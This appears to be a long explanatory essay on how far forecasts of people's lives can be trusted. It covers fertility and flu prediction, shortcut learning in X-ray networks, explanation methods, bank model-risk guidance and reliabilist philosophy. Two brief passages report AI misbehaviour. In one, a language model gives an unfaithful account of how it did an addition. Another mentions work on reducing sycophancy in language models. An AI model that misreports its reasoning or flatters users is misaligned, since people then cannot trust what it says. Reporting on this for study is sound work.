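If the main problem were too few families in the data, national records should help. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. One part of the contest used government registers covering almost six million people, and the other used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382.

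The contest scored entries by F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who do have a child. (It is the harmonic mean of the two, and 1 is perfect.)

| | Best model with registers | Best model with survey |
|---|---|---|
| New parents identified | 64% | 66% |
| Predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

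The two F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. When the researchers matched the birth rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63. Even so, a survey of about a thousand people was at least as useful as records on millions. The survey asked people whether they intended to have a child, and a regression using only their answers to that question had an F1 of 0.64.

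Once the register training data covered about 100,000 people, adding more people made little difference. Giving the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra input helped more, raising its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on people with both survey and register data.

The ceilings in the table come from a simulation of conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. These involve chance, so even someone who knew every couple's plans could not predict exactly who would have a baby within three years. The range reflects uncertainty about how many births result from contraceptive failure. The simulation leaves out luck in finding a partner or keeping a job, so the true ceiling may be lower.

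Gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method, won both parts of the contest. In the register part, two newer approaches came close with an F1 of 0.57. One was a neural network trained on sequences of life events, and the other was a language model trained further on people's records written out as text. Satish, Hafner and colleagues call the language-model approach "books of life" in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*. The contest closed in October 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since.

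*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for a language model, which was trained on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. Given a history cut off at a random point, the model predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for boosted trees. It predicted both the event and the person's age at the time correctly in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for boosted trees, so the gain is mostly in timing. The task is easier in one respect than predicting a birth within three years, because some events almost always follow others, as the end of military service follows its start.

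### Google Flu Trends

The Challenge and the Dutch contest both tested models on people from the same years as the training data. A model can pass such a test but fail when conditions change, as Google Flu Trends did.

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrived one to two weeks late, while search data took about a day. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Nature* in 2009. They compared each of 50 million common searches with the CDC's past figures and combined the 45 that fitted best. They fitted the model to data from 2003 to early 2007. When they tested it on 42 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions.

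But 42 weeks contain only about one flu season. When swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, outside the usual season, the model underestimated it. Google then rebuilt the model. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. During the winter of 2012–13, they reached more than double the CDC's figure.

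Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a likely cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead healthy or mildly ill people to search for flu. Google blamed heavy news coverage that winter. Outsiders could not work out how much each cause contributed, partly because Google never published the 45 searches in its simple formula.

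A much simpler forecast, based on the CDC's figures from a few weeks earlier and adjusted for season, had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates. Combining the two cut the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. But Google needed to keep correcting its model against new CDC data, much as Cox had advised for short-term forecasts. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

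### Forecasts for whole societies

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested forecasts of trends less regular than seasonal flu. They gave teams of social scientists past data on American life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and other trends, and asked for monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. The first round had 86 teams, and 120 teams made new or updated forecasts six months later.

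On average, the scientists did no better than simple rules such as predicting the historical average or extending the past trend in a straight line. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. The scientists might have done better in a year without a pandemic, but a government is most likely to want a forecast when conditions are unusual.

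Comparable cases are even scarcer for whole societies than for families. The United States has had 12 recessions since 1948, and their causes include oil prices, a banking crisis and a pandemic. Researchers can split the record into hundreds of months, but a model still has only those 12 recessions to learn from.

A few very large events can also account for most of the total. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 120,000 deaths from organised violence in 2021 and 237,000 in 2022, most of them in Ethiopia and Ukraine. A forecast that repeated each country's 2021 count for 2022 would have been roughly right about most countries but missed the whole increase. A forecast can therefore have a good average score across countries and still miss the wars that matter most.

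More data would fix some of these problems but not others:

| Cause of error | Would more data help? |
|---|---|
| Nobody recorded something important | Yes, if researchers collect that information. More people with the same records would not help. |
| The model has too few people to learn from | Yes, although the gains level off, as in the Dutch registers. |
| Chance events happen after the forecast | No. Forecasting over a shorter period helps. |
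| Few comparable cases exist | Slowly. Data from other countries help if those countries are similar enough. |
| Institutions or behaviour change | Recent data do. More data from before the change can make people too confident. |
| Rare, very large events dominate | Little, because even long records contain few of them. |

The Lucas critique is a special case of changing behaviour, in which the new policy itself causes the change.

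### Social forecasts that succeed

Life insurers can accurately forecast how many customers will die without knowing which ones. If an insurer has 100,000 customers aged 60, each with a 1% chance of dying within a year, it should expect 1,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of years. But the insurer's forecast is the same for every customer, so its R² for individuals is zero.

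Individual luck mostly cancels out in a large group, but the effects of an event that affects everyone do not. The age-adjusted American death rate rose by about 17% in 2020 because of COVID-19. If an insurer expected 1,000 deaths and its customers were affected to the same degree, it would have seen about 1,170, far outside the expected range.

Electricity companies can usually forecast the next day's national demand to within a few percent for similar reasons. Differences between millions of households average out, habits change little overnight, and the companies see their errors the next day. This fits the condition, which *As good as it gets* takes from earlier work, that an outcome is predictable if it has "recurred consistently under a known range of different conditions". Lundberg and colleagues likewise expect individual forecasts to work better over very short periods, or when a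 person's past value predicts the next one well.

A ministry can rely on a mortality table to budget for next year's pensions, but it has much less reason to trust a model that predicts which pensioners will fall into poverty in ten years.

### Weak forecasts can still direct help

A forecast with a low R² can still help in deciding whom to help. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying* reports that about 6% of the Challenge's training families were evicted. A model could reach an R² of 0.05 by separating a tenth of families, with a 22% risk of eviction, from the rest, with a 4% risk. Most of the families it flagged would not be evicted, but offering advice to all of them would reach more than a third of those facing eviction.

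Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the benefit of better forecasts with that of checking more people. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can examine a share α in person. If people's circumstances and the forecasts both follow bell curves, the share of the worst-off that it finds is

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

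Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching cut-off on a standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that two bell-curve variables with correlation √R² both fall below their cut-offs, so that a person is both badly off and selected. For an agency looking for the worst-off fifth, the formula gives these results:

| R² of the forecast | Share of people examined | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 20% | 20% |
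| 0.05 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 54% |

A forecast as weak as the best ones in the Challenge would double the number of worst-off people found. Once the agency has that forecast, examining 30% of people instead of 20% raises the share of the worst-off it finds by about 14 percentage points, while raising R² from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 6. The first gain is roughly 2.4 times the second, so the agency should spend its money on examining more people unless that costs more than 2.4 times as much as the better forecast. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where the bell-curve assumptions do not hold.

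The gain from a complex model is often small. Cantrell and colleagues measured a median increase in R² of 0.01 over a one-variable model. In a city of 100,000 jobseekers, raising R² from 0.2 to 0.21 would find about 120 more of the 20,000 worst-off, but so would examining about 400 more people. The increase is therefore worth buying here only if it costs less than those 400 examinations.

Waiting for better forecasts can also reduce how much harm an agency prevents. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows that the people at highest risk may suffer the harm while an agency is still gathering data about them. Suppose 100 families each have a 50% chance of eviction in each of the next two years, nobody else is at risk, and the city can fully protect 100 families. Using today's forecasts, the city would identify 60 of the 100 at-risk families.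 Helping those 60 now would prevent about 45 evictions, because three quarters of them would otherwise lose their homes within two years. If the city waits a year for perfect forecasts, about 50 families will already have been evicted, and helping the other 50 will prevent about 25 evictions.

These calculations assume that help works and that selecting the wrong person does no harm beyond the money spent. These assumptions are reasonable for an offer of job advice or rent support, but not for an investigation that could end with a child being taken from its parents. Most of the families that a weak forecast flags for investigation may have done nothing wrong.

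## What knowing a model's reasoning adds to its test record

A family that a model flags for investigation can't learn why from the model's test record. Suppose a child welfare agency uses a formula that adds two points for each earlier report of neglect, and the family's file wrongly includes a report about their neighbours. If they can read the formula, they can show that the mistake put them over the threshold. In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on the form used to calculate the score, but he couldn't show the board how much that answer mattered because the weights were a trade secret.

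Someone who knows what a model depends on can also predict which changes would make it fail. If a hospital knows that its sepsis network relies heavily on one blood test, the staff can recheck the network when the laboratory changes its equipment. If they knew only the network's AUC, they would discover any resulting problem only after the network had made errors.

Knowing what a model depends on can also reveal a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the data but has nothing to do with what the model is meant to detect. The surgical ink on photographs of skin cancer was one, and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists others from medical imaging, including chest drains and the make of an MRI scanner. A held-out test often misses shortcuts because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out,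 the test cases usually contain the same ones as the training cases.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what the networks relied on. Like the earlier teams, they took the X-rays with COVID-19 from one source and those without it from another. The 408 positive images came from a public collection that volunteers had assembled from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore separate the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without it perfectly.

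The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had a similar drop, so the networks' complexity did not cause it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the small markers that show which side of the patient is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. The maps also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. To test whether the markers affected the network's predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical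 of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

The Spanish test had already shown that something was wrong. The investigation identified a cause and gave reason to think that even the Spanish score was too high. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either country, and each of these could be correlated with COVID-19 in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, although they inferred this rather than measuring it directly.

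They recommend making explanations a condition for using such models in hospitals. But in their own study, the saliency maps only suggested where to look. Swapping the markers provided the proof, and anyone who can edit an image and rerun the network can do that. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues on similar grounds that people who can run a model at will can decide whether to trust it without understanding its workings. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines in this way.

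It is hard to know which cases to test. A model with 50 yes-or-no inputs has about 10¹⁵ possible cases, and running them all at a million a second would take 36 years. An explanation of the model helps testers choose which cases to run, and sometimes it makes testing unnecessary. If a lender's formula has no term for an applicant's sex, changing only that can't change the score. With an opaque model, even if the lender made that change for 300 applicants and saw no effect, by the rule of three it might still matter for up to 1% of applicants. Shen accepts that understanding a model can greatly reduce the data needed, and that it helps when people can't say exactly what they want the model to do.

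Finding a shortcut is strong evidence against a model, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence for it. Networks can identify a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it, so a saliency map that highlights the lungs could look reassuring even if the network relied on race. *RoentMod* (2025) reports that existing tools can identify shortcuts in X-ray models but can't measure how much those shortcuts affect performance. It therefore introduces a program that alters one feature of a real X-ray at a time, a more general version of swapping the markers.

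### Readable models and fitted explanations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to read, rather than fit explanations to opaque models afterwards. Rudin and colleagues published a readable model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check its prediction in a minute.

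A fitted explanation is a separate, simpler account of an opaque model. Some methods train a readable model to imitate the opaque one's outputs, while others estimate how much each input contributed. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that a complete description of the model would be perfectly faithful but too complex to understand, and that every simplification leaves something out.

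A rule that imitates a model can match every output and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. In the hospital where fever and a high white-cell count always occurred together, a network that used only the blood count would give the same outputs as the rule "flag patients with a fever". The network would still work on a ward where most patients take drugs that lower fever, although a doctor who read the rule would expect it to fail there. It would fail among patients whose illness or treatment keeps their white-cell count low.

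Different methods of explaining a model can also give different reasons for the same output. Suppose a model gives a sepsis risk of 40% to patients with a fever, a high white-cell count or both, and 5% to everyone else. For a patient with both, one simple method removes each input in turn and records the change. Removing either one leaves the risk at 40%, so neither seems to matter. A popular method called SHAP averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Whichever comes first adds 35 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each is credited with 17.5. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor's idea of the model would depend heavily on which one they saw.

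Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into this at work. Usually nobody can settle these disagreements, because there is no known correct explanation to compare the methods with. Schuster and Boge suggest trusting an explanation only if several methods agree on it. Each method must first give consistent results on similar cases, they add, because several methods can all be wrong in the same way.

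In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some saliency methods still produced almost the same maps, so those maps had shown the outlines of objects in the image and very little about the network.

Readable models avoid these problems, but they can be less accurate. The difference depends on the data. On Breiman's data set of letters, the single tree made almost four times as many mistakes as the forest, and nobody has found a short formula that turns the pixels of an X-ray into a diagnosis. But Caruana's readable pneumonia model slightly outperformed a random forest, and in the Fragile Families Challenge a regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. Rudin's proposal is therefore most attractive for predictions about people's lives, where complex models gain little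 accuracy and the people affected often have good reason to ask for an explanation.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation can do harm if it makes people more willing to follow bad advice. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel cite research on a "white box paradox", in which explanations increase trust even when the recommendations are wrong.

In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with maps highlighting parts of the X-ray. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. These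 lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without maps and by 9.1 points with maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. This difference could easily be due to chance. Most clinicians did not see the irrelevant highlighting as a reason to reject the advice.

Other experiments have had better results. Julian Senoner and colleagues reported in 2024 that, compared with the same AI without highlighting, an AI that highlighted parts of an image improved factory workers' inspection of electronic products by 7.7 points and radiologists' detection of lung lesions by 4.7 points. Angus Nicolson and colleagues (2025) asked sonographers to estimate from ultrasound images how far along a pregnancy was. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with a model's predictions and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically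 significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than with predictions alone.

The results may be mixed because an explanation helps more when people can check it immediately. A factory worker can look at the highlighted part of a circuit board and see whether it is defective, but a clinician who sees a highlighted area next to the lungs has to work out what that implies about the model.

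Seeing the whole model does not solve this problem. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw its simple formula were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes about unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. Explanations may be more useful to investigators like DeGrave and colleagues, who have time to test them, than to a doctor who has to decide quickly.

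### How far interpretability reaches

Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs, is still partial for large neural networks. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps between input and output in their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, the model correctly added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described carrying the one, as children learn at school. Inside the network, one set of steps had estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right.

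Researchers have had more success with narrower questions about whether a model depends on a particular concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this dependence *reliance* and reduce it during training. They minimise

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ × ω(θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and R for the usual training loss. The term ω measures how much the output responds when the unwanted concept varies inside the network, and λ sets how much weight this gets.

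In one of their tests, the training pictures showed every water bird on water and every land bird on land, so a network could get a perfect score on them by looking only at the background. After training with the penalty, the network reached what the researchers call ceiling accuracy, even for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. They got a similar result with chest X-rays, where they used an automated method to find the misleading concepts. They also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in language models with up to 32 billion weights.

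These methods deal with concepts that someone has named or a program has found, and a network may also rely on others. Fel and colleagues also caution that the penalty defines the aim of training, and what happens inside the model may differ. Researchers in medical imaging have often documented shortcuts by observing a model's behaviour. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) tries to trace a shortcut to the responsible parts of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and notes that no earlier study was known to have done this for a medical model.

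For the patient with a 40% risk of sepsis, such tools might show that the network relied heavily on which ward the patient was in, which would give the doctor a good reason to distrust the risk estimate. But even a complete account of the network would not show whether antibiotics would help, because that depends on the patient's body and the drug.

### Outcome reasoning and model reasoning

Rodu and Baiocchi distinguish two ways to judge a model. In *outcome reasoning*, people compare its predictions with what happened. In *model reasoning*, they examine how it links inputs to outputs and ask whether that fits what they know. For example, they might check that a regression predicts higher weights for taller people. Model reasoning can be done before anyone uses the model, but outcome reasoning about new conditions has to wait until the model has made predictions and the outcomes are known.

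Their four conditions for relying on outcome reasoning alone are measurement, adaptability, resilience and agnosis. If a problem fails any of them, they want model reasoning before anyone uses the model. The table applies the conditions to a website that recommends films and a court that jails people with high recidivism scores.

| Condition | Film recommendations | Recidivism scores |
|---|---|---|
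| *Measurement*: errors can be measured in use | Yes. The website learns whether people watch and like what it suggests. | Only for people who are released |
| *Adaptability*: the model can be corrected in time | Yes, often within days | Doubtful. Reoffending can take years to appear, and a recession could change the pattern first. |
| *Resilience*: accumulated error is tolerable | Yes. A bad suggestion wastes an evening. | No, for someone wrongly jailed or for the victim of a crime |
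| *Agnosis*: those concerned accept a model that may contradict their beliefs | Usually | No. Many people would object to some ways of predicting crime, however accurate. |

The film website gets no data on whether people would have liked the films it never suggests. Rodu and Baiocchi think this matters little, because the site has plenty of other good films to recommend. A court can't make up for its mistakes in this way. If it jails someone who would not have reoffended, nobody finds out, and the error can't be used to improve the model.

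Agnosis is the condition most closely tied to opacity. Rodu and Baiocchi argue that even a flawless recidivism model would be unacceptable if it worked by morally repugnant means, so people need to know how the model works. They also point out that criminal law often gives weight to the reason for an act, as when it distinguishes murder from negligent homicide. Courts might find it hard to justify jailing someone for reasons nobody can state.

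Rodu and Baiocchi imagine a county court that holds a contest for a recidivism model. Company A wins with an extremely complex model, Company B comes second with a secret one, and Company C comes third with a linear regression it is willing to publish. They think the court should probably disqualify Company A. Company B's staff may understand their own model, but everyone else would have to take their word for it. Company C's model is the only one that judges, defendants and victims can debate before the court uses it.

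Choosing Company C would still leave the outcomes missing, and the debate can reach the wrong conclusion if the participants are mistaken about crime. Knowing a model's reasoning helps most when people know something that the data leave out, as the doctors did about patients with asthma. Most fitted explanations don't qualify as model reasoning, because they describe how the model behaved on particular cases. Rodu and Baiocchi require an understanding of the model's mathematical structure that lets people work out how it would behave on other cases.

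The answer can depend on whose interests count. An administrator who uses an automated service to sort callers with mild symptoms sees thousands of results and can correct the system over time, but a caller gets one prediction and can't benefit from later corrections. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. When the Pew Research Center studied 44,792 Facebook posts by members of the US Congress, its researchers labelled about 500 by hand, trained a model to label the rest, and checked a few of its results. Rodu and Baiocchi consider this reasonable because a mistake would do little harm. If the results would redirect millions of dollars, they would want people to check many more posts.

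### What bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors have long recommended checking both a model's reasoning and its results. Guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) named three core elements of checking a model: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing. In a back-test, a bank compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes over a period not used to build the model. To establish conceptual soundness, the bank had to examine the theory, assumptions and data behind the model and compare them with alternatives.

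Suppose a bank's model of mortgage defaults uses data from a decade of rising house prices. Borrowers who lost their jobs could sell their homes at a profit and repay, so few of them defaulted, and the model passes every back-test. An expert who asks why so few borrowers defaulted can see, before prices fall, that the model could underestimate defaults when they do. The OCC made a similar point when it called validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

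The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 text. The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis, but says that examining a model's theory may be impractical for some models and suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. This makes it easier for a bank to justify using an opaque model.

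These substitutes can be much weaker than a theory. An interpretability measure may not reflect how the model actually works, and a second mortgage model built on the same ten years of rising prices would probably agree with the first. The 2011 guidance warned that such agreement could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of the bank's models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

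The April guidance does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or AI agents that take actions. In November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess them. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may consider explainability when rating the risk of each use, along with other factors such as the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The framework creates no new requirements. It bases risk more on what could go wrong than on how complex the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based program with permission to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents (OCC, 2026).

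## Whether a reliable track record is enough to justify belief and action

Most people can't explain how their eyes and brain let them see that a door is closed, but they are justified in believing that it is. Reliabilists think this is because eyesight usually produces true beliefs. If so, a doctor could be justified in believing an opaque model's forecast because the model's forecasts are usually correct. Some critics reply that reliability is not enough to justify the belief. Others agree that the belief is justified but deny that it justifies acting on the forecast.

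### Reliabilism

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave reliabilism its best-known form in 1979. He held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false ones. The required share of true beliefs is vague, but it is well above half and can be less than 100%. David Armstrong had earlier compared knowledge to the reading on a good thermometer, which reliably matches the temperature. Someone can rely on that reading without knowing how the thermometer works.

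The theory seems to fit predictive models well. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that someone who believes everything a model outputs will be right as often as the model is in the relevant cases.

In 1980 Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, with the story of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York, and to many people this belief seems unjustified. Some reliabilists answer that people judge beliefs by a mental list of processes they have found reliable, and clairvoyance is not on it. A doctor whose hospital has tested its sepsis network has the kind of evidence Norman lacks, while a doctor who assumes the network must be good because the hospital bought it is closer to Norman's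 position.

The evidence also has to be independent of the model. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver, Roxanne, believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she notes that the tank is full and the gauge was right, and she eventually concludes that the gauge is reliable. No reading could have led her to any other conclusion. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it counts sepsis diagnoses as correct predictions when its staff made them partly because the network raised an alert.

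### Durán's indicators of reliability

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has adapted the theory to algorithms under the name *computational reliabilism*. According to Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. They can judge its reliability by three types of indicator:

1. *Technical performance.* The algorithm makes few errors on validation data, its developers handled the data carefully, and similar methods have worked before.
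2. *Scientific practice.* Experts in the field helped to design the algorithm, and its categories fit established theories and evidence.
3. *Social assessment.* Other scientists have debated the results, tried to replicate them and tested them.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency cannot justify trust in an opaque model. A program that explains the model is itself an algorithm, so users need a reason to trust its explanation, and adding another program to explain the first raises the same question. This is a good argument against relying on fitted explanations, which can misdescribe a model. It has less force against readable models such as Cynthia Rudin's, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent, since in one passage they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing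 reliability.

Durán's main example of an accurate but unreliable algorithm is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used photos of about 730 men convicted of crimes or wanted by the police, and about 1,120 other men. The network's AUC was 0.954, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, although AUC measures only how well the network ranked them. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had probably found a real pattern in the photos.

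Durán thinks this network would not justify anyone in believing that a man is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to research on either. A simpler objection is that the photos of criminals came largely from the police and the others from the internet, so the network may have learned to tell the two sources apart, as the COVID-19 networks did with X-rays. A better test could have exposed this without a theory of crime, but the testers would have needed to know how the photos were produced.

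Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used in early 2020 to look for drugs against COVID-19. It suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán considers this suggestion better justified than one from a system that only finds patterns in data, because BenevolentAI combines established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. Researchers then tested the drug in trials. In RECOVERY, a large British trial, 12% of patients assigned baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. BenevolentAI's scientific basis was a good reason to test the drug, but doctors needed the trials to justify prescribing it widely.

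Durán admits he has no general way to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two people could accept his theory and still disagree about whether a particular model is reliable.

### The generality problem

Every belief belongs to many classes of belief, and each class can have a different success rate. Conee and Feldman use this point against reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree outside. He formed the belief by perception, by eyesight, and by looking at a maple tree in good light. Reliabilists have to specify which of these processes must be reliable for his belief to be justified.

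The choice can change the verdict on a model. Suppose the hospital tests yes-or-no forecasts from its sepsis network on 10,000 patients, 700 of whom develop sepsis:

| Class of forecast | Number of forecasts | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts | 10,000 | 92% |
| Forecasts of sepsis | 1,000 | 45% |
| Forecasts of sepsis for patients who looked well | 100 | 15% |
| The same, for pregnant patients | 2 | 50% |

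A forecast of sepsis for a pregnant patient who looks well belongs to all four classes. The 92% is no reason to believe that she will develop sepsis, because it comes mostly from correct forecasts that patients would not develop it. Narrower classes are more relevant to her, but they contain fewer patients, and the last has only two. The narrowest possible class contains only her own forecast, so its accuracy can only be 0% or 100%.

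Some reliabilists hope to settle the question through psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which people watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and mostly agreed on how to describe what the characters had done. Such agreement may settle the question for eyesight, but most people would say that the doctor "believed the computer", which gives the unhelpful 92%. Another reply is that rival theories face the same problem, which is a fair defence of reliabilism but doesn't help the doctor choose a class.

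Hospitals can deal with the problem in practice by using the narrowest class that still has enough cases, and by separating groups they have reason to expect will differ. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested a commercial program that classified people's gender from photos. Its overall accuracy of about 88% gave a darker-skinned woman little reason to trust it, because it was right for only 65.3% of darker-skinned women, compared with 99.7% of lighter-skinned men.

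### London's argument and the double standard

Alex John London defends opaque models in medicine without needing a general theory of justification. London argues that because medicine's knowledge of causes is often incomplete and can turn out to be wrong, being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check that it is accurate. Doctors already prescribe drugs that have been shown to work but whose mechanism is unknown. Hospitals that insisted on explanations might reject the more accurate model in favour of one with a plausible but mistaken rationale.

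As with drugs, though, the evidence has to match how the model is used. A test on held-out data can support relying on the sepsis network's risk estimates, but clinicians also need a trial to justify following its treatment recommendations.

Defenders of opaque models also accuse their critics of a double standard. Durán and Jongsma cite John Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that medical AI should be more transparent than human decision-makers. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, give the example of an expert bird-watcher who recognises a rare flycatcher at once. The expert is justified in the belief even without being able to fully explain how they identified the bird, while a novice who guesses correctly is not.

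People's explanations can also be wrong. In an experiment that Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2010, shoppers tasted two jams and chose one. The researchers secretly switched the jams, then asked the shoppers to taste their chosen jam again and explain their choice. They did the same with teas. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and when they missed one, they gave reasons for preferring something they had not chosen.

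An expert who can't explain everything can still answer questions and respond to new information. If a nurse says that a thermometer was broken, a doctor can reconsider the diagnosis, while a model that predicts sepsis will keep using the false reading until someone corrects it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adds that experts share enough background with their colleagues for them to partly reconstruct each other's reasoning. A model used in hundreds of hospitals can also repeat the same mistake in all of them. These differences justify testing a model more thoroughly than a single doctor, but not demanding a complete explanation that no doctor could give.

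### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that experts usually aren't much more accurate than models. If they were, their limited ability to explain themselves would matter less. Meehl considered questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would violate parole, and assumed that the expert and the formula had the same information.

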